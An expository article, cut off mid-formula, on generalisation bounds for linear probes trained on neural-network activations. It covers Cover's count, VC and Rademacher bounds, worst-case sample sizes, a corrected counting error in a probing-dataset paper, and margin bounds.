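# What a linear probe can reliably learn from finite data: generalisation bounds and overfitting

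## What a linear probe is and what a guarantee about it would say

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a label from the internal activations of a frozen neural network, one whose weights stay fixed while the classifier learns. The label is a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or an email is spam. Researchers train probes to find out whether the activations encode that property simply enough for a weighted sum to detect it. Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* as a way to study a network's layers. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) tentatively traces the idea slightly further back, to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word embeddings, which are fixed vectors that represent words.

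For several years, researchers used probes mainly as analysis tools, to map which linguistic properties different layers encode. By 2026, AI companies were also using them, along with more complex variants, to monitor deployed models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind Google DeepMind's misuse probes for Gemini, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was deploying probes on Claude's internal activity to flag potential misuse.

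In both uses, someone has a finite set of labelled examples and wants to draw conclusions about cases outside it. Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies this kind of inference. It began in Russia in the 1960s (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008, *Statistical Learning Theory*). Its best-studied problem is sorting objects into classes, which is also what a probe does.

### How a researcher builds a probe

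The researcher collects texts and labels each one 1 if it has the property and 0 if not. She runs each text through the network, chooses a layer and a token position (a token is a word or a piece of one), and records the activations there. These activations form a vector h of d numbers, the text's representation. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), for example, uses the last token of the sentence, usually a punctuation mark, while Kramár and colleagues use a layer from the middle of the network and, for their linear probe, average the score over all tokens.

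From here on the texts themselves play no part. What remains is a table with n rows, one per example, and d columns, plus a column of labels. On this table the researcher fits a logistic regression, which gives the label 1 the probability

p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a vector of d weights, b is a single number, and σ squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the w and b that minimise

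−(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + α‖w‖².

The sum is the cross-entropy, which is large when the probe gives the correct labels a low probability. The second term penalises large weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. In the grammaticality study, the researchers tune α on a separate development set, which requires extra labelled data. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, train probes for spam and dishonesty on as few as one to ten positive examples. In their main results they keep the penalty fixed, reasoning that someone with only a handful of confirmed cases of misbehaviour can't spare any for tuning.

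The probe classifies a new text by computing w · h + b and assigning the label 1 if the result is positive. Its decision boundary is flat and divides the d-dimensional space of representations in two.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations, which have 4,096 dimensions, distinguish spam from ordinary email. She has 3,000 labelled emails, half of them spam. She trains a linear probe on 2,000 and keeps the other 1,000 for testing. The probe correctly classifies all 2,000 training emails and 900 of the 1,000 test emails. Having more dimensions than training examples is not unusual. The original probe in *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of whether language models represent possible continuations in advance, had 5,376 dimensions and 2,625 training examples.

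### True error and its two parts

The theory's definitions refer to a population, here the supply of labelled emails from which the researcher's 3,000 came. The true error of a probe is the probability that it misclassifies a new example from that population. The training error is the share of its own training examples that it misclassifies. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error. The researcher can't compute the true error without the whole population, but the test emails give an estimate of 10%. The training error in the example is zero, so the gap is about 10 percentage points.

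A probe can have a small gap and still be inaccurate. A classifier that ignored the email and tossed a coin would be wrong about half the time on both the training emails and new ones, so its gap would be close to zero. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf likewise note that good generalisation in this sense means only that the training error is a reliable estimate of the error on new emails.

The other reference point is the best linear probe, the linear classifier with the lowest true error, which unlimited data would allow one to find. Write R for true error, ĥ for the trained probe and h* for the best linear probe. Then

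R(ĥ) = R(h*) + [R(ĥ) − R(h*)].

The approximation error, R(h*), is what would remain after any amount of further labelling. It is large if the chosen layer does not place spam and ordinary email on opposite sides of a flat boundary, or if many of the labels are wrong or ambiguous. The bracket is the estimation error, the excess that comes from having only n examples. (Textbooks differ on where to start counting. von Luxburg and Schölkopf measure approximation error from the best conceivable classifier of any shape, which takes label noise out of it. Counting from zero leaves the noise in.)

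The researcher's 10% error might be 9 points of approximation error and 1 of estimation error, or 2 and 8. The test result would be the same in both cases, but she would need to respond differently. If the best linear probe is wrong 9% of the time, labelling another 10,000 emails can lower her error by at most 1 point, so she should try a different layer. She should label more emails if the best probe is wrong only 2% of the time.

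Real networks differ in this respect. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023) applied a finer version of the split to linear probes on 169 image networks. When the probe trained on the full ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, its accuracy was 76% on one network, SwAV, and 74% on another, MSN. With three labelled images per class, the order reversed, with 37% for SwAV and 63% for MSN. Across the best networks of each year, the probe's finite training data had become the largest source of error. These figures come from image networks of some years ago and may not carry over to language models. Sample size affects probes on language models too, though. In *Before the Choice*, the score on one control rose from 0.394 to 0.621 and then 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 examples to 421 and 852.

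### Why a perfect fit can mean nothing

Overfitting occurs when training adapts the probe to accidents of its examples, so that the training error falls well below the true error. The usual warning sign is a suspiciously low training error, but when d exceeds n, a training error of zero is barely informative.

Finding weights w that give exactly +1 for each spam email and −1 for each ordinary one means solving 2,000 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns. As long as no representation is a weighted sum of the others, a solution exists for any list of targets. The researcher could replace her labels with coin tosses and still find a linear classifier that fits all 2,000, though it would be right only half the time on new emails with new tosses. A perfect fit is therefore not evidence that the activations have anything to do with spam, because one would be available even if they didn't.

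A strong penalty or duplicate emails with contradictory labels can keep the probe from fitting the training set perfectly. Still, a perfect fit is often possible in practice. *RAPTOR* (2026), a study of penalised logistic probes, found the training set linearly separable (some linear classifier labels it without error) in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer.

Comparing d with n shows that the training error is uninformative, but it does not determine the true error, so the probe may still be good. The one in the example fits its training data perfectly and is right on 900 of 1,000 new emails, which would not happen if the labels were coin tosses. In practice, *Before the Choice* warns that probes can overfit substantially, whereas Kramár and colleagues saw no overfitting or only a mild amount on their validation data, even after 1,000 passes over the training set.

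### The form of a guarantee

A generalisation bound usually has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the generalisation gap is at most ε". The researcher chooses δ, say 0.05, and ε follows from the theory. It shrinks as n grows and increases with the richness of the set of classifiers available in training. The bound is vacuous if ε is so large that it rules nothing out, for instance if it only guarantees an error rate of at most 1.6.

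The probability in this statement comes from the random draw of the sample. Once the researcher has her 2,000 emails and her probe, the probe's true error is a fixed number, though she doesn't know it. If δ = 0.05 and a hundred researchers each drew their own 2,000 emails and trained their own probe, on average at most five of them would end up with a gap above ε. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, cautions that concluding "this probe's true error is probably close to its training error" takes a further step of reasoning.

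The bound also has to account for how training selects the probe. If a classifier is chosen before looking at the data, the law of large numbers implies that its error rate on the sample gets close to its true error rate as the sample grows. That argument doesn't apply directly to a trained probe, because training picked it from all linear classifiers for doing well on the same examples used to measure its error. The classical solution is a bound that holds for every linear classifier at once, so it covers whichever one training selects.

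Such a bound brings a second guarantee with it. Write R̂ for training error, and suppose that training and true error differ by at most ε, in either direction, for all linear classifiers. Suppose also that the trained probe has the lowest training error of them all, as it does in the example, where that error is zero. Then

R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε ≤ R̂(h*) + ε ≤ R(h*) + 2ε.

The first and last steps use the bound, and the middle step uses the fact that no linear classifier, including h*, does better than ĥ on the training data. The trained probe is therefore within 2ε of the best linear probe. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) state the guarantee for probes in this second form, relative to the best classifier, to estimate how many examples are needed to compare two probes.

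The theory assumes little about the population, which may have any distribution and noisy labels, but it does require the following.

- **Independent examples.** Each email must come from the population without regard to the others. von Luxburg and Schölkopf accept this for a large collection of digits in many people's handwriting and reject it for chemical compounds that researchers hand-picked for drug testing. The 2,625 examples in *Before the Choice* belong to 226 families, so they may amount to fewer than 2,625 independent pieces of evidence.
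- **One fixed population.** The emails on which the researcher later uses the probe must come from the same source as those on which she trained it. A bound for last year's emails does not cover this year's.
- **A representation fixed in advance.** If she tries 30 layers and keeps the one with the best result on her 2,000 emails, training has in effect chosen from 30 sets of linear classifiers, and a bound for a single layer no longer applies as it stands. The same worry arises if the network itself learned from the probe's examples, as in the standard ImageNet test, where both train on the same images.

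Probing studies of large language models rarely meet all of these conditions.

### Three claims that one result may have to support

A researcher who reports "900 of 1,000" might mean that her probe is accurate on new emails of the same kind. She might mean that it is close to the best linear probe, so that the 90% reflects the layer and not just her shortage of data. Or she might mean that the network represents whether an email is spam. Published work often conflates these claims. Belinkov notes that authors take good probe accuracy to show the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining those words.

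The accuracy claim can hold without the claim about the best linear probe. If the true error of the researcher's probe is 10% and the best linear probe errs on 2% of emails, she has a usable spam detector, but the layer separates the two classes far better than she would conclude from her result.

If the best linear probe instead has an error rate of 9.5%, her probe is accurate and nearly optimal, but the network may still not represent spam itself. The spam in her collection may be longer, or full of web links, and the activations may carry a trace of that. Even an untrained network's activations can carry such traces. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) trained linear probes on an untrained network and reported a median accuracy of 0.653 on the residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads and updates) and 0.802 on the hidden units, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

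Learning theory can in principle support the first two claims, because both are about error rates in a stated population. The claim about representation is not about error rates, and a larger sample would not help support it. Even with unlimited emails from the same collection, the researcher would only learn more precisely how well length and links predict her labels.

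## How many labellings a linear probe can fit, and the worst-case bounds that follow

A bound that holds for every linear classifier at once has to cover an infinite set, because the weights w and the bias b can take any real values. But on a fixed set of n examples, most of these classifiers make the same predictions as others. Tilting the decision boundary slightly, without crossing any example, leaves every prediction the same. The bound can therefore depend on how many different labellings linear classifiers can produce, where a labelling assigns 0 or 1 to each example. There are 2ⁿ possible labellings, and the share that linear classifiers can produce measures how freely a probe can adapt to its training set.

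### Cover's count

The formula for this number, usually named after the information theorist Thomas Cover and dated 1965, is older. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, stated it and credited half a dozen earlier authors, whose proofs all follow one by the mathematician Ludwig Schläfli. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation for classifiers without a bias. The version below includes the bias, which has the same effect as one extra dimension.

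The points must be in general position, meaning that no point lies on the line through two others, on the plane through three others, and so on up to the hyperplane through d others. L(n, d) is the number of labellings that linear classifiers can produce on n such points in d dimensions.

Now add one more point. Take any labelling of the old n points that a linear classifier produces, and ask whether some boundary that produces it passes exactly through the new point. If one does, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling grows into two new ones. If none does, the new point's side is forced and the old labelling grows into only one. So the new total is the old total plus the number of old labellings that allow a boundary through the new point. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, which leaves the same problem in d − 1 dimensions.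 Hence

L(n + 1, d) = L(n, d) + L(n, d − 1).

A single point has two labellings, so L(1, d) = 2. In zero dimensions only the bias remains and all points get the same label, so L(n, 0) = 2. The recursion is the one that generates Pascal's triangle, and its solution is

L(n, d) = 2 · [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)],

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n − 1, and is zero when k is larger than n − 1.

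For example, linear classifiers can label three points in a plane in all 8 ways. When a fourth point is added, L(3, 1) = 6 of these labellings allow a boundary through the new point, so each extends in two ways, while the other 2 extend in only one. This gives 14 of the 16 possible labellings, which matches the formula's 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. If the four points form a convex quadrilateral, the missing two labellings are those that give one pair of opposite corners one label and the other pair the other label, since no straight line separates the two pairs. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, the missing two are those that give the inner point a different label from all three corners.

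### The count in 4,096 dimensions

Dividing L(n, d) by 2ⁿ gives the probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin come up heads at most d times. This makes the formula easy to apply to the running example, where d = 4,096.

When n is at most 4,097, there are at most 4,096 tosses, so the number of heads can't exceed 4,096 and the probe can fit every labelling. At n = 8,194 there are 8,193 tosses, and 4,096 heads or fewer is exactly as likely as 4,097 or more, so the probe can fit half of all labellings. The fraction it can fit drops abruptly, from about 98.5% at 8,000 examples to about 1.2% at 8,400.

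Cover summarised this as a capacity of two random patterns per adjustable weight. If the researcher labelled emails by coin toss and added them one at a time, a linear classifier could fit them all up to an average of 8,194 emails, with a standard deviation of about 90. Her training set of 2,000 emails is far smaller.

Cover also asked whether a perfect fit determines the label of a new point. He called the point ambiguous if two linear classifiers both fit the training set perfectly but disagree about it. By the argument above, this happens exactly when a boundary that fits the training set can pass through the new point. For a labelling chosen at random from those a linear classifier can fit, the probability of ambiguity is therefore L(n, d − 1) / L(n, d). When n is smaller than d, both numbers equal 2ⁿ and the probability is 1. For every new email, the researcher could find one linear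 classifier that labels it spam and another that labels it ordinary, both perfect on her 2,000 training emails. The probability stays close to 1 until there are about two examples per dimension, then falls slowly, reaching 10% at about eleven examples per dimension, or 45,000 emails in her case.

Her probe may still do better than guessing, because Cover assumed that every labelling that fits is equally likely and left out two things that help in practice. Examples of the same class tend to lie close together, and training methods tend to place the boundary midway between the classes. When d exceeds n, the labels alone do not determine the prediction for a new email, so if a probe predicts well, it must be because of how the data are arranged and which perfect fit the training method selects.

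Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that the other assumption, general position, usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures, and they extend the count to such cases. For an arbitrary set of points, they use the rank, which is the number of dimensions the points span together, and the Kruskal rank, which is the largest number s such that every s of the points are linearly independent. When the two differ, the number of labellings lies strictly between Cover's count for the Kruskal rank and his count for the rank. If the data fall into several components, the capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions spanned by any one component.

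If the researcher's 2,000 representations lay exactly in a 500-dimensional subspace of the 4,096 dimensions, the capacity would be about 1,000, and almost no coin-toss labelling of her emails would fit. A perfect fit would then be evidence of a pattern in the labels. But the count ignores distances, so if the emails also vary even slightly in the other 3,596 directions, every labelling fits again, though possibly only with very large weights. Measurements are needed to tell which case is closer to real activations.

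### VC dimension and uniform convergence

The VC dimension of a set of classifiers, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest n for which the classifiers can label some set of n points in all 2ⁿ ways. For linear classifiers with a bias it is d + 1, which follows from Cover's formula. These classifiers can fit every labelling of d + 1 points in general position. With d + 2 such points they can fit only 2ᵈ⁺² − 2 labellings, two short of the total, as with the four points in the plane. They can fit even fewer if the points are not in general position. In the running example the VC dimension is therefore 4,097.

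Häberle and Bölcskei describe the difference between VC dimension and Cover's capacity as a difference in quantifiers. VC dimension requires only that some set of points of that size allow every labelling. Capacity is the number of points beyond which most labellings no longer fit, for almost every set of points. In the example, the VC dimension is 4,097 and the capacity is 8,194.

To turn the count into a generalisation bound, the proof adds a hypothetical second sample of n emails. If some linear classifier has a true error far above its training error, it will probably also make many more mistakes on the second sample than on the first. The infinitely many linear classifiers produce at most L(2n, d) different labellings of the 2n pooled emails. For any one of these labellings, the probability that a random split of the pool into halves puts far more mistakes in one half than in the other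 shrinks exponentially with n. Adding up these probabilities over all the labellings bounds the chance that any linear classifier has a large gap between its true error and its training error. The proof works as long as the number of labellings grows more slowly than the individual probabilities shrink.

This is uniform convergence: with enough data, training error is close to true error for all the classifiers simultaneously. A refined version of the argument gives the following textbook bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every linear classifier:

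true error ≤ training error + √(2 ln L(n, d) / n) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

With n = 2,000, the probe can fit every labelling, so L is 2²⁰⁰⁰ and the first square root is √(2 ln 2), about 1.18. With δ = 0.05, the second adds 0.03. The researcher's training error is zero, so the upper bound on her probe's error rate on new emails is 121%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%.

More data would not help until n exceeds 4,097, because up to that point L(n, d) equals 2ⁿ and the main term stays at 1.18. Beyond that, L(n, d) grows roughly like (en/d)ᵈ, where e is about 2.718, and its logarithm grows much more slowly than n, so the main term shrinks. Even with zero training error, a probe would need about 150,000 training emails before the bound guaranteed that it beats a coin toss. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 requires about 33 million emails, or about 160 million under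 an older textbook version of the bound with larger constants.

A sharper bound, which covers only classifiers with zero training error, guarantees a true error of at most 5% from about 1.8 million examples. This is far fewer than the looser bound requires, but a linear classifier can reach zero training error on 1.8 million emails only if the layer separates spam from ordinary email almost perfectly.

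All these numbers apply only when the network is frozen. *Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer* (2026) applies a VC argument to a linear classifier with eight classes on the 3,584-dimensional internal states of the language model Qwen-7B. The VC dimension grows in proportion to the number of classes times the number of dimensions, here 8 × 3,584 = 28,672. According to the paper, the bound becomes vacuous if training also adjusts the network, because the network's millions of trainable parameters then make up most of the count.

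### Random labels as a measure of capacity

Cover's count depends only on n and d as long as the points are in general position. Rademacher complexity, a related quantity, depends on the representations themselves. To compute it for a set of classifiers, one labels each training example +1 or −1 by coin toss, finds the classifier that agrees best with these labels, and averages its agreement over many rounds of tosses. Agreement is 2a − 1, where a is the fraction of labels the classifier gets right, so a set that can fit every labelling has a complexity of 1, and a single classifier chosen in advance has a complexity of 0.

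Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, quote a standard bound: the true error is at most the training error plus this complexity plus a small term that depends on δ. For the researcher's probe, the bound is 0 + 1 + 0.09, which is as vacuous as before. However, she can estimate the complexity by experiment. If she retrains the probe on coin-toss labels and it fits only 60% of them, its complexity is about 0.2. That would make the bound informative, at least if training finds the best fit. Computing the complexity exactly requires finding the best classifier for every set of tosses, which Becker and colleagues note is infeasible for deep networks.

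Their own experiments apply this idea to image networks by attaching an extra linear layer and training it to predict random labels, without letting this training affect the rest of the network. On ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet, the linear layer eventually predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. They also froze the network at different stages of its training and trained a new linear layer at each stage. On the untrained network, this layer failed to fit the random labels. Random-label accuracy was also close to zero when the linear layer was attached after the network's first layer, and it rose with depth.

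How much a linear classifier can fit in practice thus depends on the representation, which a count based on n and d leaves out. The 70% figure doesn't apply to probes, however, because the network had already trained on the images that the linear layer had to label. Becker and colleagues also don't fix the number of random classes, so their accuracies aren't directly comparable with coin tosses.

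Lower capacity does not always improve predictions. When Becker and colleagues penalised the network for making random labels predictable, its test accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, a smaller image collection, the same penalty lowered test accuracy but left training accuracy unchanged. They suggest that memorising individual examples can help when the training data contain too few examples of some kinds.

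### Why a better proof would not be enough

The gap between 2,000 emails and 33 million is partly an artefact of crude mathematics, but no uniform bound could help the researcher. She has 3,000 emails in all, fewer than 4,097, so if they are in general position, linear classifiers can label them in every possible way. One of these classifiers labels all 2,000 training emails correctly and all 1,000 test emails wrongly, and a uniform bound has to hold for that classifier too.

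Training would be unlikely to select that classifier, but in the worst case the probe it does produce can also have a high true error. Suppose a population contains only 4,097 different emails, all equally likely, with representations in general position, and a coin toss has fixed the label of each one. Some linear classifier labels all of them correctly, so the best linear probe has a true error of zero. But knowing one email's label doesn't help predict another's. A sample of 2,000 draws, some of them repeats, would leave about 61% of the emails unseen, and any probe trained on it would label only half of these correctly on average. Its training error could be zero while its true error averaged about 31%. No choice of penalty or training method could improve on that average.

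Noisy labels increase the number of examples needed. Suppose annotators now call each of the 4,097 emails spam either 60% or 40% of the time, with a separate coin toss deciding which for each email. The best linear probe predicts the more likely label for every email and errs 40% of the time. A probe that predicts the less likely label for a quarter of the emails errs 60% of the time on those, which adds 5 percentage points to its overall error. To get within 5 points of the best probe, the researcher must therefore identify the more likely label for at least three quarters of the emails. The best method is a majority vote among the labels she has for each email, which requires eleven or twelve labels per email on average, or nearly 50,000 examples in total.

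The same construction shows how the requirement grows. To detect a coin's bias, the number of tosses must grow with the inverse square of the bias. If the researcher wants to get twice as close to the best probe, one can make the tendencies half as strong, and she then needs four times as many labels for each email. Since she has to do this for d + 1 emails separately, the number of examples needed to get within ε of the best linear probe is of order d/ε². The upper bound from uniform convergence grows at the same rate, apart from a logarithmic factor that more careful proofs remove. The course notes *The Fundamental Theorem of PAC Learning* state the general result for a fixed accuracy: the number of examples needed to learn a set of classifiers is proportional to its VC dimension, with matching upper and lower bounds. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", after the form of the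 guarantee.)

Loose constants therefore explain much of the gap between 50,000 examples and 33 million, but not the gap between the researcher's 2,000 and 50,000. A bound that holds for every population, including the one just described, cannot guarantee her a probe within 5 points of the best one from 2,000 emails.

Her actual result was much better than the worst case. An error of 10% on new emails would be very surprising in the population with coin-toss labels, where the average is 31%. In real email, the label of one message carries information about similar messages. VC dimension leaves this out because it depends only on the set of classifiers, not on the population.

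*The Probe Paradigm* (Rege, 2024), a workshop paper, studies the worst case for probes specifically. Its abstract describes a formal framework for probing generative models, results on sample complexity, and proofs of "significant limitations in probing strategies in the worst case". It concludes that a comprehensive audit of a complex model might be hard even for someone with full access to its internal representations. The lower bound above also suggests this, at least for audits that rely on small labelled datasets. But both are worst-case results, so they don't settle the empirical question of whether the properties auditors care about resemble coin tosses or spam.

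### How much data a comparison of two probes needs

Zhu and colleagues tried to use a bound of this kind to recommend how many examples a probing dataset needs for comparing two setups, such as probes on two different networks. Probing datasets range from fewer than 200 examples to more than 100,000, and there was no quantitative method for choosing a size.

Instead of counting labellings, they count classifiers. A computer stores each weight with finite precision, so the number of possible probes, |F|, is finite. A textbook bound then says that with probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of the classifier with the lowest training error is within

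√(2 ln(2|F|/δ) / n)

of the accuracy of the best classifier in F. Their procedure starts with a small pilot study, which gives two scores, R₁ and R₂. The researcher sets the bound equal to half the difference, |R₁ − R₂|/2, and solves for n. The reason for taking half is that if each score is off by less than half the difference, the order of the two setups can't reverse. She then adds validation and test data in proportion. With a split of 4:1:1, which the experiments use, the total is one and a half times the training set.

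The rule assumes that training finds the classifier with the lowest training error. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that real training can fall short of this, but they give no bound for the shortfall. The rule also relies on the pilot difference, which is uncertain.

#### The numerical example

To illustrate the bound, Zhu and colleagues take representations with D = 4,096 dimensions, as in the running example. The probe has D + 1 weights, counting the bias, and each weight is 32 bits, so it has 2³² possible values. With δ = 10⁻⁸ and n = 65,536, they get a bound of 0.039. They say 40,000 examples are enough for a bound of 0.05.

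These figures depend on a counting error in the preprint, which gives the number of possible probes as 2³² × (D + 1). Each weight can take 2³² values independently of the others, so the correct number is (2³²)ᴰ⁺¹. In the same way, a two-digit code has 10 × 10 = 100 possibilities, not 10 × 2 = 20. The natural logarithm of the correct number is about 90,900, whereas that of the preprint's number is about 30.

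| | Count as printed | Correct count |
|---|---|---|
| Number of possible probes | 2³² × 4,097 | (2³²)⁴⁰⁹⁷ |
| Bound at n = 65,536 | 0.039 | 1.67 |
| Examples needed for a bound of 0.05 | about 40,000 | about 73 million |

The right-hand column is a recalculation and does not come from Zhu and colleagues. With the correct count, the bound in their example is vacuous because it exceeds 1, the largest possible difference between two accuracies. The 73 million is of the same order as the figures from Cover's count, as expected, since both bounds grow in proportion to the number of weights. *Tighter Learning Guarantees on Digital Computers via Concentration of Measure* notes that classical bounds for finite-precision models can have large constants, which depend on the dimension and the machine's precision.

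The mistake carries over to the recommended dataset sizes, which match the printed count. In one comparison, a pilot difference of 0.1313 led to a recommendation of 22,263 training examples, whereas the correct count gives about 8 million.

It also undermines one of the paper's checks. Zhu and colleagues plotted the bound around the accuracies of probes trained on subsets of different sizes, and all but one of the results fell inside it. For BERT, a 2018 language model used here with 768 dimensions, the corrected bound is still about 0.72 at the largest training size, 65,536 examples. Almost any set of accuracies would stay within 0.72 of their mean, so the agreement isn't evidence for the bound.

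#### Measured statistical power

The other half of the study concerns statistical power and does not use the bound. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference, and researchers commonly aim for at least 0.8. Zhu and colleagues compared pairs of probes with McNemar's test, which uses only the examples that exactly one of the two probes classifies correctly. If the first probe alone is right on *a* examples and the second alone on *b*, the test statistic is (*a* − *b*)² / (*a* + *b*), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

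Suppose the researcher trains a second probe on another layer and it classifies 880 of the 1,000 test emails correctly, compared with 900 for the first. If the first probe alone is right on 60 emails and the second alone on 40, the statistic is 400/100 = 4.0, and the difference is just significant. If those counts are 80 and 60, the accuracies are the same, but the statistic is 400/140, about 2.9, and the difference could easily be chance.

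To estimate power, Zhu and colleagues repeatedly drew subsets of the test data, ran McNemar's test on each, and recorded how often the result was significant. They repeated this for several training runs with different random seeds. The sentence-probing tasks came from the SentEval collection. In one, the probe predicts a sentence's tense, in another it detects whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, and in a third it sorts sentences by length. The researchers used BERT, two sentence encoders, and 300-dimensional GloVe word embeddings.

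Comparing two representations takes more test data when the real difference between them is smaller. One experiment added random noise to GloVe's vectors and compared the noisy version with the original on the tense task. The comparison reached a power of 0.8 with 1,024 test examples when the noise variance was 0.1, but needed up to 16,384 when the variance was 0.03.

The other comparisons showed the same pattern. "Damaged BERT" in the table is a copy of BERT that Zhu and colleagues trained for 200 steps on sentences with scrambled words. The small neural network is a probe with one hidden layer of 20 units.

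| Comparison and task | Accuracy difference in the pilots | Test examples for sufficient power | Recommended training examples (as printed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and damaged BERT, swapped words | 0.088 to 0.149 | 256 | 17,331 to 49,647 |
| BERT and GloVe, tense | 0.009 to 0.049 | 4,096 | 158,315 to 4,600,037 |
| Linear probe and small neural network, sentence length | 0.025 to 0.049 | 3,072 | 40,001 to 148,437 |
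| Linear probe and small neural network, swapped words | 0.007 to 0.022 | more than 16,384 | 801,472 to 7,757,460 |

In the last comparison, even the largest test set did not have enough statistical power. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the two probes might not differ at all, in which case the recommended sizes are meaningless. When the difference is very small, for example half a percentage point, they advise repeating the pilot study or rotating the training, validation and test portions of the data to see whether the difference persists.

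The recommendations also depend heavily on the pilot. For BERT and GloVe, the largest recommendation is 29 times the smallest, because one pilot happened to show a difference of only 0.009. Zhu and colleagues attribute such jumps to training runs that ended with a poor classifier.

They report that the recommended sizes always had sufficient power in the comparisons that did not collapse in this way. This remains true with the correct count, because it only makes the recommendations larger, but it is weak evidence for the method. For BERT and damaged BERT, 1,024 training and 256 test examples were already enough, while the smallest printed recommendation was 17,331 training examples, which the correct count would raise to several million.

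The measurements are still valid because they come from the probes' actual predictions. They suggest that a few hundred test examples are enough to detect a difference of about 13 points between two probes, while a difference of about 3 points takes several thousand. These figures come from a few tasks and from models much smaller than today's, and they depend on how often the two probes disagree. Power is also narrower in scope than the bound was meant to be. A significant result indicates only that one trained probe is more accurate than the other on this kind of data. Either probe may still be far from the best linear probe for its representation, and their order could change with more training data.

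## Bounds that replace dimension by margin, spectrum or description length

The worst-case bounds are vacuous at 2,000 examples because the only property of the representations they use is the number of coordinates. Other bounds replace this number with a quantity that can be small even in 4,096 dimensions. This quantity may be based on how far the boundary is from the examples, how many directions the activations mainly vary in, or how many bits it takes to describe the probe. Whether it is small depends on the researcher's data.

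### Margin

Multiplying w and b by the same positive number doesn't change any prediction, so we can scale them so that w has length 1. The score w · h + b is then the signed distance from h to the decision boundary, positive on the spam side. Suppose no representation is longer than R, and the probe classifies every training email correctly at a distance of at least γ from the boundary. The largest such γ is the margin.

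The Rademacher complexity of these scores does not depend on d. Leaving out the bias, their best agreement with coin-toss labels σᵢ = ±1 is

max over w of (1/n) Σ σᵢ (w · hᵢ) = (1/n) ‖Σ σᵢ hᵢ‖,

because the best w points in the direction of the sum. The sum is a random walk of n steps, each at most R long. Since the steps partly cancel, the walk ends on average no further than R√n from where it started, whether it takes place in 3 dimensions or 4,096. The complexity is therefore at most R/√n.

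To get from scores to errors, the proof uses a penalty that is 1 on the wrong side of the boundary and falls to zero at distance γ on the right side. The smaller γ is, the more steeply the penalty falls, which multiplies the complexity by 1/γ. The textbook result holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every w of length 1:

true error ≤ (share of training examples misclassified or closer than γ) + 2R/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

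If R/γ = 10, the middle term is 0.45 at n = 2,000. With δ = 0.05, the last term adds 0.03, so the researcher's probe errs on at most 47% of new emails, which barely rules out guessing. Reducing the middle term to 0.05 takes 160,000 emails, far fewer than the 33 million from Cover's count but 80 times as many as she has.

A probe can fit its training data perfectly with a ratio far above 10. Linear separability only means that γ is greater than zero, and γ is tiny if a spam email's representation almost coincides with that of an ordinary email. The margin can't exceed the average agreement between scores and labels, so for coin-toss labels it is at most about R/√n, or R/45 for 2,000 emails. The middle term is then at least 2, so the bound is useful only for larger margins. If the representations all have length R and are at right angles to one another, every labelling reaches a margin of exactly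 R/√n. The *RAPTOR* study found that most of its training sets were separable, which doesn't settle whether a margin bound would be informative for those probes.

A few difficult emails need not make the bound useless, because the first term accounts for them. Suppose the researcher sets γ to R/5 and 15% of her training emails lie closer to the boundary than γ. The bound is then 0.15 + 0.22 + 0.03 = 0.40, which is lower than before.

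Multiplying all activations by 10 leaves R/γ unchanged, because R and γ both grow tenfold. But a single large coordinate can greatly increase R/γ. If 4,095 coordinates have a typical size of 1 and the last has a size of 1,000, the length of a representation rises from about 64 to about 1,002. If that coordinate is unrelated to spam, γ stays the same, R/γ rises from 10 to about 157, and the middle term rises from 0.45 to 7. The researcher would then need 39 million emails instead of 160,000 to bring that term down to 0.05. She can avoid this by rescaling or dropping the coordinate, but she should decide how to do so without the training labels, for example by using a separate set of unlabelled emails.

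Both R and γ can be measured on the training set. The root-mean-square length of the training representations can replace R if the last term is made somewhat larger. The bound requires γ to be fixed in advance, but proving it for a whole grid of values at once loosens it only slightly. The researcher therefore does not need to know in advance how spam is arranged in the layer. With 2,000 emails, the bound guarantees better accuracy than guessing if R/γ is below about 10.6.

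### Effective dimension

After subtracting the mean, the mean squared length of the representations is the sum of the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of their covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance along the corresponding eigenvector, called a principal direction. Margin bounds use only the sum, but the individual eigenvalues also indicate whether the variation is spread over thousands of directions or concentrated in a few.

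A common definition of effective dimension is

d(τ) = Σ λⱼ / (λⱼ + τ),

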